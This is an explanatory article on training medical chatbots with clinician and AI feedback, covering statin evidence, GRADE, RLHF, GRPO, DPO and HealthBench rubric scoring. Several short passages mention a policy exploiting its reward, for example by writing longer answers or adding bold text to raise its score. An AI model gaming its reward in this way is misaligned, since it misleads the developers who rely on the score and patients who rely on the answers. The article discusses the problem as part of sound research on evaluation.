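# Using Human Feedback to Train Language Models on Medical Evidence and Health Claims

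## Medical evidence and the basics of training on human judgement

Companies shape how their chatbots answer health questions partly by training them on human judgement. Physicians compare answers or write criteria for good ones, ordinary users click to show which answers they liked, and training makes the favoured kinds of answer more likely. Often a language model evaluates the answers instead of people. This training is good at producing answers that evaluators rate highly, but those answers may not agree with the medical evidence or improve the health of people who act on them.

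### A question about statins

Suppose a healthy 55-year-old asks a chatbot whether to take a statin. Statins are daily pills that lower LDL cholesterol, the kind that builds up in artery walls. Doctors prescribe them to many people who have never had a heart attack or stroke, hoping to prevent a first one. There is little dispute that statins reduce these risks. *Statins recommended for primary prevention of cardiovascular disease in adults* (Medical Xpress, 2022) reports that Roger Chou of Oregon Health & Science University and colleagues drew on 26 studies and found fewer deaths, strokes and heart attacks among people on statins.

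How much a statin helps depends on the person's starting risk. Suppose, for illustration, that it cuts the risk of a heart attack or stroke by a quarter. Among 1,000 people with a 12% risk over ten years, the number who have one falls from 120 to 90, so 30 people benefit. Among 1,000 people with a 4% risk, it falls from 40 to 30, so 10 people benefit. The other 990 take a pill for a decade with no heart attack or stroke prevented, and they may have side effects.

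Someone has to judge how much risk justifies a statin, and expert bodies have set different thresholds. The US Preventive Services Task Force (USPSTF), an independent panel that grades preventive care, published its advice in 2022, and *Statin Use for the Primary Prevention of Cardiovascular Disease in Adults* (2023), a clinical summary, lists the grades. For people aged 40 to 75 with at least one risk factor (diabetes, smoking, high blood pressure or unhealthy blood fats), the panel recommends that clinicians start a statin if the ten-year risk is 10% or more (grade B) and offer one selectively if it is between 7.5% and 10% (grade C). For people aged 76 or older, it judges the evidence insufficient to recommend for or against starting one. The recommendations don't cover a 55-year-old with none of those risk factors.

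In March 2026 the main US heart societies replaced their 2018 guideline. According to the American Heart Association's *2026 Guideline on the Management of Dyslipidemia* (2026), the new guideline covers evidence up to late 2024 and uses a new risk calculator called PREVENT. Khan and Eaton, in a guide for clinicians, describe PREVENT as more accurate and up to date than the equations it replaces. EBSCO, a publisher of clinical reference tools, summarizes the bands for ten-year risk as 3% to under 5% for borderline, 5% to under 10% for intermediate and 10% or more for high. Doctors who are unsure about a borderline or intermediate patient can order a scan for calcium in the heart's arteries. They may also consider a statin for someone aged 30 to 59 whose ten-year risk is under 3%, if the 30-year risk reaches 10% and LDL cholesterol is between 160 and 189 mg/dL.

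According to EBSCO, the lower thresholds rest mainly on one large meta-analysis, a statistical pooling of earlier trials, in which the expected benefit began to exceed the expected harm at a ten-year risk of about 3%. No new trial prompted the change. The effect on practice could still be large. The American College of Cardiology's *Long-Term ASCVD Risk Drives Expanded Statin Eligibility By 2026 Dyslipidemia Guideline* (2026) (ASCVD is disease caused by clogged arteries) estimates that nearly 25 million more US adults now qualify for a statin. Patient Care Online (2026) reported a separate estimate of about 21 million.

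A good answer to the 55-year-old therefore has to be correct about what statins do and convey that the evidence is strong for people at high risk and weaker for people at low risk. It also has to explain that two respectable bodies recommend statins at different thresholds. It can't settle whether this person should take one without knowing their blood pressure, cholesterol, and smoking and diabetes status, or how they feel about taking a pill every day for decades. It should therefore suggest next steps, probably getting the measurements taken, working out the risk and talking it over with a clinician. A model that learned mostly from text written before March 2026 could write a fluent answer and still apply the wrong thresholds.

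### How many people ask

OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) gives the largest recent count, with more than 300 million people a week asking ChatGPT health-related questions as of July. Five weeks earlier, OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) put the number at 230 million. OpenAI gave no reason for the increase, so some of it may come from a change in what counts as a health question. Many of these people ask when clinics are closed. OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026) found that seven in ten US health conversations took place outside the hours of 8am to 5pm.

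Those are a company's figures about its own product, but outside counts are consistent with them. Rutgers University's *State of the Prompt* analyzed 3.4 million ChatGPT conversations that a panel of US volunteers shared between July 2025 and June 2026. One in ten was mainly about health, a larger share than for any other subject. KFF's *1 in 3 Adults Are Turning to AI Chatbots for Health Information* (2026) found that 32% of US adults had used chatbots for this purpose in the past year. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) reported a share of 34% in a June 2026 survey of 3,488 US adults. A quarter of all adults surveyed used chatbots to work out what was causing their symptoms, 22% to read up on treatments, and 15% to help decide whether to see a doctor.

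That last use matters because a doctor is the person most likely to catch a bad answer. Gallup found that 14% of people who had recently used AI for health information, or about 14 million US adults, had skipped a visit to a provider in the past 30 days because of what they read. Some of those visits were surely unnecessary, but Gallup's figure doesn't show how many.

### What counts as strong evidence

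Evidence-based medicine means deciding on care by combining the best available research with clinical expertise and the patient's values. To sort good studies from bad, people usually start with the evidence hierarchy, which ranks types of study by how well they guard against error. Systematic reviews of randomized trials sit near the top, followed by single randomized trials. Below them come cohort studies, which follow groups of people over time, and case-control studies, which start from people who already have a disease and look back for causes. Reports of individual cases and expert opinion are near the bottom. Versions of the hierarchy differ in their number of levels. In *Med-R3*, Lu, Liang and colleagues (2025) trained a model to search medical literature, using a six-level hierarchy and having another language model assign each document to a level.

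Randomization ranks high in medical evidence because it deals with unmeasured differences between patients, a problem that more data can't fix. In ordinary medical records, people who take statins may do better than people who don't because they are also more likely to go to check-ups, exercise and finish their prescriptions. Or they may do worse because doctors prescribed statins to people already in poor health. Researchers can adjust only for the differences they have measured. If a coin toss decides who gets the drug, the two groups will be alike on average in everything else, measured or not, so a difference in heart attacks that is too big for chance must come from the drug.

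For years, observational studies suggested that hormone therapy after menopause protected women's hearts. In 2002, the Women's Health Initiative, a randomized trial of more than 16,000 women, reported that combined hormone therapy did not protect their hearts, and the trial's first results showed slightly more heart disease in the treated group. A language model trained on everything published by 2001 would have had plenty of support for the wrong answer in its training data.

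A single trial can still mislead, through bad luck or an unusual set of patients. Systematic reviews guard against this. The reviewers set their question and their rules for including studies in advance, which stops them from picking the studies they like. They then search for every study that qualifies, check each for flaws and combine the results, often with a meta-analysis. A clinical practice guideline turns the evidence into advice as of a given date. Panels that agree on every trial can still give different advice, because they also have to judge whether ten fewer heart attacks and strokes per 1,000 people are worth the other 990 taking pills without that benefit.

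The hierarchy on its own is too crude, since a sloppy randomized trial can be worse than a careful cohort study. GRADE, a system that many guideline panels use to rate certainty, treats the study type only as a starting point. The panel takes one outcome at a time, say heart attacks, and looks at the whole body of evidence on it. Randomized trials start at "high" certainty and observational studies at "low"; the other levels are "moderate" and "very low". The panel then moves the rating down for any of five reasons:

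- the studies have flaws that could bias them
- their results disagree with one another
- they tested different people, treatments or outcomes from the ones in question
- they are too small to pin the effect down
- studies with unwelcome results have probably gone unpublished

It can also raise the rating of observational evidence if the effect is very large, if the effect grows with the dose, or if the likely biases would have hidden the effect rather than created it.

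For the statin question, the evidence on heart attacks in high-risk people would start at high certainty and might well stay there. For a 55-year-old at 3% risk, a panel might lower the rating one level because most trial participants were at greater risk. It might perhaps lower the rating for deaths by another level, because few people at such low risk die during a trial. This is only an illustration, and the USPSTF and the heart societies use their own grading schemes. The certainty of the evidence for a drug can differ between people and between outcomes, and a chatbot that simply reports "strong evidence for statins" leaves out those differences.

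GRADE also separates certainty from the strength of a recommendation. A panel can be sure that a drug has a small benefit and still make only a weak recommendation, because sensible patients would make different choices.

### From pretraining to reinforcement learning

In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next word, or piece of a word, across an enormous collection of text. It learns a great deal of medicine this way. But pretraining rewards accurate prediction regardless of the text's quality, and the collection includes supplement advertisements and patient forums as well as systematic reviews. Unless developers filter the text, the model can learn a common error more strongly than a correct claim that rarely appears.

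The next stage is fine-tuning on example answers. People, or sometimes a stronger model, write good replies to sample questions, and the model learns to imitate them. After this stage, it answers a question about statins instead of continuing the text with more questions. Imitation is limited because the model trains only on the written replies and gets no signal about other answers it might have given.

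In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, each answer receives a score, and training shifts the model towards the ones that scored well. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the score usually comes from a reward model, which is trained on human judgements, often choices between two answers, to predict how people would rate a new answer. Some developers instead have a judge check the answer against a rubric, a list of weighted criteria for that question.

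Either way, the standard aim is to maximize expected reward minus a penalty for drifting from the starting model:

$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\Big( \mathbb{E}_{y\sim \pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\, r(x,y)\;-\;\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big)$$

Here $x$ is a question from the training collection $D$, and $y$ is an answer. The policy $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, which assigns a probability to every possible answer, and $\theta$ stands for its billions of adjustable numbers. The reward $r(x,y)$ is the score for answer $y$ to question $x$. The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ means an average over questions and the policy's answers to them. The reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the model from before reinforcement learning began. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy has moved from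 that copy. It is the average of $\log(\pi_\theta(y\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x))$ over the policy's own answers, so it is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities and grows as the policy assigns more probability to answers that are unlikely under the copy. The number $\beta$ sets how strongly the policy is penalised for moving away from the copy.

Developers include the penalty because they don't fully trust the reward. Without the penalty, the policy may start producing odd text that happens to score well. Some developers still set $\beta$ to zero, particularly when the reward is hard to exploit.

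The formula has an exact solution, which shows what the training is reaching for, even though real runs only approximate it:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

The formula multiplies the starting model's probability for each answer by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward. Suppose two answers about statins were equally likely at the start and one earns a reward 0.1 higher. With $\beta = 0.1$, that answer becomes about 2.7 times as likely as the other. If the gap is 0.7, it becomes about 1,100 times as likely. A modest but consistent preference among evaluators, perhaps for a confident tone, can therefore make the model almost certain to answer that way. However, an answer that the starting model would almost never write needs a very large reward advantage to become common.

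### Four answers, four advantages

A popular practical way to approach that solution is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024. GRPO has the policy answer the same question several times and grades each answer against the others. Suppose the policy writes four answers to the 55-year-old, and a judge scores them from 0 to 1.

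| Answer | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Explains that the benefit depends on risk, asks for the missing facts, suggests a risk calculation with a clinician | 0.9 | +1.4 |
| Describes benefits and side effects correctly but asks nothing about the person | 0.6 | +0.2 |
| Advises seeing a doctor and adds little else | 0.5 | −0.2 |
| Advises a statin for everyone over 50 | 0.2 | −1.4 |

The average reward is 0.55, and the standard deviation, which measures the spread, is 0.25. Each answer's advantage is its reward minus the average, divided by the standard deviation, so the first gets (0.9 − 0.55) / 0.25 = 1.4. Training then raises the probability of the words in answers with a positive advantage and lowers it for the rest, with a cap on how much one update can change these probabilities. Older methods trained a second network to estimate the expected reward. GRPO uses the group's average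 instead, which saves a lot of computing.

If all four answers get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the scores, whether the answers were all excellent or all dangerous. An advantage also measures only how an answer compares with the others, so a bad answer can earn a high one. If the rewards had been 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, the last answer would have earned an advantage of about 1.7, more than the good answer in the table.

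In the basic version, every word in an answer also gets the same advantage. If the first answer had misstated the cholesterol threshold and the judge had missed it, training would have made the wrong number more likely, along with the rest of the answer.

### Three targets

These formulas work the same way whatever the reward measures, even if it is a score for rhyming. What a model learns about medicine from this stage therefore depends on what the reward measures, and people would like it to measure three things.

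One thing human feedback can measure is whether evaluators approve of a response. Approval is the easiest kind of feedback to collect, and companies collect a lot of it. By June 2026, physicians working with OpenAI had reviewed more than 700,000 example responses, and the company turned their feedback into rubrics. OpenAI describes the rubrics as tools for measuring progress and does not state in either of its summer announcements whether they also supply a training reward. In a separate comparison covering 3,500 reviewed responses, a panel of physicians rated those from the model GPT-5.5 Instant above ones that other physicians had written with unlimited time and internet access. This result is impressive, and it measures approval. Kikuchi and colleagues also measured approval when they found that 47% of people who use chatbots for health find the information extremely or very helpful and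 only 5% find it unhelpful, though these users mostly can't check what they were told.

Training can also target what the evidence supports. Experts often approve of answers that match the evidence, which is the reason for asking them. But a physician who hasn't caught up with the 2026 guideline may mark down an answer that applies it correctly, and a reader may prefer a firm recommendation to an honest statement that certainty is low. Someone has to compare answers with trials, reviews and current guidelines to target the evidence directly, and has to keep doing so as these sources change.

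The last is what helps patients, meaning what happens to their health afterwards. An answer can be faithful to the evidence and still do no good because the reader misunderstands it, can't afford the appointment, or stops taking the pills after a month. Any benefit from a chat comes through what the person does next. Guideline researchers face a similar gap. Patient Care Online points out that the study behind the estimate of 21 million newly eligible adults did not estimate how many heart attacks and strokes the change would prevent or how many side effects it would cause. To learn which answer would help the 55-year-old, researchers would have to give people different answers and track their health for perhaps ten years, whereas a rating usually arrives within minutes.

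## Learning from clinicians' comparisons of answers

The easiest judgement to collect from a clinician is which of two answers is better. A physician comparing two replies to the 55-year-old's question about statins can usually pick one within a few minutes, without writing anything or deciding whether a reply deserves six or seven out of ten. RLHF for chatbots developed around choices like this, and the first medical developers to use it adopted the same method.

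### From a choice to a reward

The model writes two answers to the same question, and a clinician picks the better one. After collecting thousands of these choices, developers train a reward model on them. The reward model is usually a copy of a language model with a new final layer that outputs a single score for a whole answer instead of predicting the next word. Developers then use reinforcement learning, with GRPO or an older method, to train the answering model, or policy, to get higher scores.

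To turn choices into numbers, developers use the Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952 for ranking things from paired comparisons. It assumes that each answer has a hidden reward, and that the chance of a rater preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between their rewards:

$$P(A \succ B \mid x)=\sigma\big(r(x,A)-r(x,B)\big)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,A)-r(x,B))}}$$

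The symbol $\succ$ means "is preferred to", and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. If two answers have equal rewards, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. Training adjusts the reward model to make the clinicians' choices as probable as possible.

Suppose 20 clinicians compare two answers about statins and 15 prefer A. For the model to give A a 0.75 probability of being preferred, the fitted gap between the two rewards must be ln(0.75/0.25) = ln 3, or about 1.1. In practice, most pairs are compared by only one or two clinicians, and the reward model estimates the gap by generalizing from similar answers to other questions. Only the gap is meaningful, because adding 5 to both rewards would leave every probability the same. The clinicians' choices, like GRPO's advantages, therefore only compare answers with one another.

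The gap depends on how many raters agreed, not on how wrong the losing answer was. *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset* (2024) notes that the Bradley–Terry model gives the probability of a preference but not its extent. Suppose 15 of 20 clinicians prefer answer A to answer B. The gap is ln 3, or about 1.1, whether they prefer A because B leaves out a useful sentence about muscle pain or because B misses a dangerous interaction between a statin and an antibiotic. If 19 of 20 prefer A because its layout is tidier, the gap is ln 19, or about 2.9, so good layout is rewarded more than avoiding the interaction.

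Training then magnifies the gap, as follows from the formula for the ideal policy. If A and B start out equally likely and $\beta = 1$, the trained model writes A three times as often as B, which matches the clinicians' votes. With $\beta = 0.1$, the ratio is $3^{10}$, or about 59,000 to one, so the model would almost never write B even though a quarter of the clinicians preferred it.

### Skipping the reward model

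Training a separate reward model and then running reinforcement learning against it is expensive and often unstable. Rafailov and colleagues found a shortcut in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), usually called DPO. They took the formula for the ideal policy and solved it for the reward:

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

The term $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible answer to the question, which nobody can compute. But it is the same for both answers to a given question, so it cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other, and the Bradley–Terry model needs only that difference. Developers can therefore train the policy directly on the clinicians' choices by minimizing

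$$-\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)$$

where $y_w$ is the answer that the clinician chose and $y_l$ is the one that lost. Each pair pushes up the probability of the winner relative to the loser, measured against the frozen copy of the model. The push weakens as the policy comes to favour the winner more strongly.

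DPO saves computing, but it keeps the Bradley–Terry assumption and its consequences. If 15 of 20 clinicians prefer A, training pushes towards the same ratio of 59,000 to one at $\beta = 0.1$. DPO also usually learns from a fixed collection of answers, which may differ from those the policy writes later in training. Even so, it is simple enough that *TLRS-DPO* (2026) calls it the foundation of modern preference methods.

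### The early medical systems

*Towards Expert-Level Medical Question Answering with Large Language Models* (Singhal, Tu and colleagues, 2023) reports the best-known early comparison of medical answers, which was used to evaluate a model, not to train one. Physicians compared answers from Google's Med-PaLM 2 with answers by other physicians to 1,066 consumer health questions. The physicians who wrote answers had no time limit and could look things up. The raters, who came from a pool of 15 in the US, the UK and India, preferred the model's answers on eight of nine measures. They judged that its answer better reflected medical consensus 72.9% of the time.

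Google used these rankings only to evaluate the model. Med-PaLM 2 learned by imitation, from 193,000 multiple-choice exam questions and 64 examples of longer answers. The developers weighted the longer examples to make up a quarter of the training mixture. So physicians could prefer a model's answers to those of other physicians even when it hadn't been trained on physicians' preferences. A smaller survey from 2026, *Assessment of Physician Preferences for Large Language Model–Generated Responses Across Geographic Regions*, found that physicians also ranked answers from GPT-4 and Meta AI above physician-written ones, whatever their region or years of experience.

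In *Zhongjing*, Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2024) used clinicians' rankings to train a Chinese medical model of the same name with 13 billion parameters. They pretrained it further on medical text, fine-tuned it on dialogues and then applied full RLHF. Six annotators, all medical postgraduates or practising physicians, ranked 20,000 of the model's outputs. Each ranking of four answers gave six pairs, and the reward model was trained on all of them. When two annotators disagreed about an order, another medical expert decided.

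The annotators followed nine written rules in order of priority:

| Group | Rules, from most to least important |
|---|---|
| Safety | accuracy, patient safety, medical ethics |
| Professionalism | understanding the question, clarity, asking the patient for missing information |
| Fluency | coherence, consistency, warm tone |

If two rules conflicted, the higher one took priority, so an accurate but cold answer was supposed to rank above a warm but wrong one. The developers also found questions on which all four answers might be wrong. A ranking would still have put one of them first, so they rewrote such answers by hand as an apology and an admission of not knowing.

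Yang and colleagues compared versions of the model with and without RLHF. Safety and answer length improved most, and professionalism and fluency improved only a little. The safety gain is fairly convincing because human experts judged it. The researchers also counted longer answers as an improvement, taking length as a sign of more information, but that is harder to accept without checking the extra text. The finished model beat the other Chinese medical models in most comparisons but fell behind ChatGPT, a far larger model, on safety.

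LLaMA-Clinic used much less of the physicians' time. In *Towards Adapting Open-Source Large Language Models for Expert-Level Clinical Note Generation*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2024) trained this 13-billion-parameter model to write up a clinic visit from a transcript. These notes are easier to judge than answers to health questions, because the transcript contains most of what the note should say. In each round, the model in training and its teacher, Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro, each wrote a note, and the researchers used Gemini's as the preferred note for DPO. They assumed that Gemini's notes were generally better and checked this by hand in each round, rather than having someone compare every pair.

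Three physicians then took over the labelling for two more rounds of DPO. For each visit, they picked the best and worst of three notes and corrected mistakes in the best one before it was used for training. Otherwise, the model would have learned the note's errors along with its strengths. Although this stage used only 147 transcripts, the physicians' labelling took longer than any other part of the project.

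Four other physicians then read notes on 40 visits without knowing who or what had written them. They rated LLaMA-Clinic's notes acceptable or better in 92.8% of individual judgements. On a five-point scale, its notes scored slightly higher than physicians' notes for completeness (4.2 against 4.1) and slightly lower for accuracy (4.2 against 4.3). Gemini's own notes scored highest on all three criteria, so two rounds of physician feedback did not make LLaMA-Clinic better than the model that taught it. Wang and colleagues suggest that physicians may forgive small inaccuracies in a note that needs less editing. That may be reasonable when a doctor will check the note before filing it, but no doctor checks the answer when a member of the public asks about statins.

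### AI feedback in place of clinicians

Clinicians are expensive, and training needs a lot of comparisons. The cost limits even evaluation. *The Aloe Family recipe for open and specialized healthcare LLMs* (2026) trained open medical models with DPO and had to restrict its human evaluation to the larger ones, even though it could invite physicians from a mailing list of 13,000. A language model can compare thousands of answers in an afternoon and apply the same instructions each time. HuatuoGPT, a Chinese model that Zhongjing competed with, had already used GPT feedback for its RLHF.

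An AI's preferences may not resemble a good doctor's. In *Exploring LLM-based Data Annotation Strategies for Medical Dialogue Preference Alignment*, Dou, Zhang and colleagues (2024) started with 4,000 unlabelled pairs of replies in medical conversations, each with one reply from a real doctor and one from ChatGPT. They labelled the pairs in three ways and trained the same model on each set of labels with DPO.

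In the simplest method, GPT-4 chose the better reply. In another, GPT-4 scored replies against rules, such as checking the patient's condition carefully before making a diagnosis, which the researchers took from a flowchart of a consultation. In the last, GPT-4 drew up a plan for each patient, chose the reply that fitted the plan better, and wrote a new reply if neither fitted. The trained models then interviewed simulated patients in 72 cases, with at most five exchanges each, and people scored the conversations against checklists.

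| Source of the labels | Key symptoms found (%) | Key tests recommended (%) | Correct diagnoses (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before preference training) | 10.8 | 26.3 | 39.1 |
| GPT-4's own choice | 6.6 | 42.2 | 44.2 |
| GPT-4 with flowchart rules | 24.1 | 41.1 | 56.7 |
| GPT-4 with a plan for each patient | 32.1 | 58.6 | 67.5 |

Training on GPT-4's unaided choices improved the tests and diagnoses the model suggested, but made it worse at asking patients about their symptoms. Dou and colleagues attributed the decline to GPT-4's preference for ChatGPT's replies, which tended to answer without asking the patient anything. GPT-4 chose ChatGPT's reply in 59% of pairs and the doctor's in 32%. A model trained this way would be more likely to give the 55-year-old a fluent general account of statins and less likely to ask about blood pressure.

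When the researchers repeated the experiment with another base model, the percentage of symptoms found fell only slightly, from 15.9% to 14.5%, so the size of the drop should not be given much weight. Written rules outperformed GPT-4's bare choice with both base models, and that difference was much larger than this drop. The result for patient-specific plans is harder to interpret because that method added new replies to the training data as well as new labels.

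Later systems mostly combine AI and human labels. A well-documented example is QuarkMed, a 32-billion-parameter model from the Chinese company Alibaba. *QuarkMed Medical Foundation Model Technical Report* (Li, Yan and colleagues, 2025) describes a loop for medical accuracy that starts with a few answers scored by people. A language model learns from these to reason about an answer and then score it. It scores many new answers to produce pairs of better and worse ones. Those pairs, together with some that people labelled, train a Bradley–Terry reward model. Answers that the reward model scores wrongly or ambiguously go back to human annotators, so that experts work on the doubtful cases, and the loop repeats.

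For helpfulness, which is easier to judge, people still labelled the pairs directly. Li and colleagues expected the policy to exploit this reward, for instance by writing longer answers, so they kept relabelling new samples from training and updating the reward model. When they compared GRPO with DPO, GRPO scored 3.84 out of 5 overall, against 3.49 for DPO, and did better on honesty, though DPO's answers were more comprehensive. This was one company's test on one model, but it fits the worry about learning from a fixed set of pairs, as DPO does. QuarkMed also had a separate training stage with checkable rewards, such as matching a diagnosis code. Li and colleagues report that reinforcement learning helped most where such checks existed, while counselling, patient education and lifestyle advice lagged behind.

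A loop like QuarkMed's can correct an AI judge's errors only where someone notices them. *CLR-voyance* (2026), a project on decisions about hospital patients, tested five AI preference models on pairs of answers about which two clinicians had agreed. In a set of spine cases, the clinicians preferred a small specialized model to GPT-5 in 85.6% of the decisive verdicts. All but one of the off-the-shelf preference models agreed with them less than 15% of the time, about what a judge would score by picking GPT-5 every time. On obesity cases, the same preference models agreed with the clinicians 72–80% of the time. A developer who had validated a judge only on the obesity cases would have missed its errors on the spine cases, and more labels from that judge would have enlarged the training data without improving it.

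### What one comparison can carry

Even if clinicians supplied every label, comparisons would still have limits. One limit is that a comparison can't penalize an error the rater misses. Suppose one answer about statins uses an out-of-date threshold but reads better than a correct one. If 20% of clinicians spot the error and always reject the answer, while the other 80% judge by the writing and choose it 70% of the time, the wrong answer wins 56% of comparisons and gets the higher reward. More raters would only make the estimate of 56% more precise. In this example, at least 29% of clinicians have to notice the error before training favours the correct answer.

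Clinicians may well miss things because they compare answers quickly. *MedArena* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) collected 1,571 preferences from clinicians who put their own questions to pairs of anonymous models. The median time on a pair was 55 seconds. Preferred answers had a median length of 4,386 characters and the others 3,804, so a typical pair has around 1,300 words and would take about five minutes to read at an ordinary pace. Some clinicians may have started reading while the text was still appearing, and experts skim well, but many can't have checked every dose and date.

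The evidence is mixed on whether clinicians prefer longer answers. Those lengths suggest they do, but length no longer predicted the choice once Wu and colleagues accounted for formatting and for which models were competing. Bold text still did, and lists counted slightly against an answer. The ranking of the models hardly changed after these adjustments, so presentation does not seem to have decided which models ranked highest. It could still matter in training, where the policy can keep adding bold text as long as doing so raises the reward model's score.

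*Preferred, Not Safer* (Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues, 2026) is the largest test of what clinicians' choices reflect. It used a platform on which more than 736 clinicians made 26,804 blinded comparisons and also rated answers for accuracy, harmlessness and other qualities. In the 5,168 comparisons with full ratings, clinicians chose the answer they had rated less accurate only 2.1% of the time, and the one they had rated more harmful only 4.0% of the time. But in 39% of these comparisons they had rated the chosen answer no more accurate than the other, and in 46% they had rated it no safer. In most of these cases, they had rated the two answers equal on that quality.

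Elhassan and colleagues conclude that preference is a poor proxy for safety. That seems a little strong, since the two seldom conflicted. Ties in accuracy are still a problem for training, because the reward model is given a winner and a loser even when the clinician saw no difference, and it learns from whatever decided the choice. Length, clarity and completeness together predicted choices slightly better than accuracy and harmlessness did. However, the two sets of features overlap a lot, and completeness is partly a measure of medical quality, since an incomplete answer may leave out a warning. The study also misses errors that clinicians overlooked, because the same person chose between the answers and rated them.

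A preference also doesn't show why the clinician chose one answer over the other. Only 153 of the 1,571 preferences in MedArena came with an explanation. About a third of these explanations mentioned depth and detail, a fifth mentioned accuracy, and a tenth mentioned references or current guidelines. For the other 1,418 preferences, a reward model would have to infer whether the clinician had noticed an invented reference or only liked the headings. Zhongjing's annotators applied nine rules in order of importance, but gave the reward model only their rankings.

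To partly repair rankings of models, Elhassan and colleagues reversed a clinician's choice before fitting the Bradley–Terry model if the clinician had rated the losing answer higher for accuracy or harmlessness. This removes outright contradictions between choices and ratings but leaves ties unchanged. Other developers have moved towards writing down the reasons for preferring an answer. Dou and colleagues wrote flowchart rules for the course of a consultation. Li and colleagues gave QuarkMed a judge with explicit instructions on style and format, partly because they could add a rule as soon as they saw the model exploiting a gap. A written rule, such as one requiring an answer about statins to ask for blood pressure and cholesterol, also gives the same verdict whether the competing answer is good or terrible.

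## Scoring answers against physicians' written criteria

Most such rules fit only one kind of question. A rule about asking for cholesterol, for example, doesn't apply when a parent asks about a child's fever. In May 2025 OpenAI released HealthBench, a public test for which physicians wrote a separate rubric for each of 5,000 health conversations. OpenAI presented it as a way to measure models, but within months researchers were using similar rubrics to train them.

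### How HealthBench scores an answer

OpenAI worked with 262 physicians practising in 60 countries on HealthBench, according to HTN's *OpenAI introduces HealthBench benchmark for evaluating capabilities of health AI systems* (2025). HLTH (2025) describes the benchmark's conversations as simulated exchanges between an AI model and either a clinician or a member of the public. Each ends with a user message, and the model under test writes the reply.

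The rubrics contain 48,562 criteria, about ten per conversation. Physicians assigned each criterion points based on how important they thought it was. According to TechRound, a criterion can be worth up to 10 points or carry a penalty for misdirecting the user. GPT-4.1 judges whether the reply meets each criterion. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* reports that its judgments matched those of physicians about as often as physicians agreed with one another.

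The score is the number of points earned divided by the most that a reply could earn:

$$s=\frac{\sum_j w_j\,m_j}{\sum_{j:\,w_j>0} w_j}$$

Here $w_j$ is the number of points for criterion $j$, and $m_j$ is 1 if the judge decides the reply meets it and 0 if not. The denominator adds up only the positive points, so a reply that meets every criterion with positive points and none with negative points scores 1.

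Suppose a physician wrote this rubric for the 55-year-old's question about statins:

| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| Explains that the benefit depends on the person's risk | +10 |
| Asks about blood pressure, cholesterol, smoking and diabetes | +5 |
| Mentions muscle pain as a possible side effect | +3 |
| Tells the person to start a statin without knowing their risk | −8 |

One reply explains the role of risk and mentions muscle pain, but then tells the person to start a statin. It earns 10 + 3 − 8 = 5 points out of 18, a score of about 0.28. Without that advice, it would have earned 13 points and scored 0.72. The physician can therefore use point values to express how bad an error is, which a choice between two answers doesn't allow.

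However, adding up points lets good features offset a bad one. A reply that only says to ask a doctor meets none of these criteria and scores 0, so the reply with the rash advice ranks above it. The penalty would have to exceed 13 points to reverse that order, but no HealthBench criterion carries more than 10. A physician who wanted the cautious reply to score higher would have to notice the problem and add another penalty.

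Each criterion belongs to one of five axes: accuracy, completeness, communication quality, context awareness, and instruction following. Context awareness includes noticing that important facts about the person are missing. OpenAI also sorted the conversations into seven themes, such as emergency referrals and health data tasks, so developers can see which kinds of questions a model handles badly.

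HealthBench has two smaller versions. HealthBench Hard has 1,000 conversations chosen for their difficulty. HealthBench Consensus keeps only criteria that at least two physicians validated, so it depends less on one doctor's opinion. Consensus is now so easy that it no longer separates good models. In the results OpenAI published for GPT-5 in 2025, the older GPT-4o already scored 88.7% on it and GPT-5 scored 95.7%. In the same chart, GPT-4o scored zero on HealthBench Hard. Some of its replies must have met some criteria, but penalties can cancel the points, and reported scores cannot go below zero.

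### Physicians' own scores

OpenAI also asked physicians to write replies and scored them on the same rubrics. The Decoder reports that in tests with models from September 2024, physicians could improve a model's reply by editing it, while replies they wrote unaided scored lowest. By April 2025, unedited replies from GPT-4.1 and o3 outscored physicians' replies.

OpenAI released a harder test, HealthBench Professional, in April 2026. It covers tasks that clinicians bring to a chatbot for consultations, documentation and medical research. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*, about a third of the examples came from doctors deliberately looking for the models' weaknesses. OpenAI also over-represented the hardest conversations by a factor of 3.5. The physicians who wrote answers for comparison had unlimited time and could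 use the internet.

| Source of the answers | Published | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians | April 2026 | 43.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | April 2026 | 43.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | April 2026 | 47.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | April 2026 | 48.1 |
| GPT-5.4 in ChatGPT for Clinicians | April 2026 | 59.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | September 2026 | 60.5 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 64.7 |

The September scores come from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which adjusts them for answer length, so comparisons with the April scores may be only approximate.

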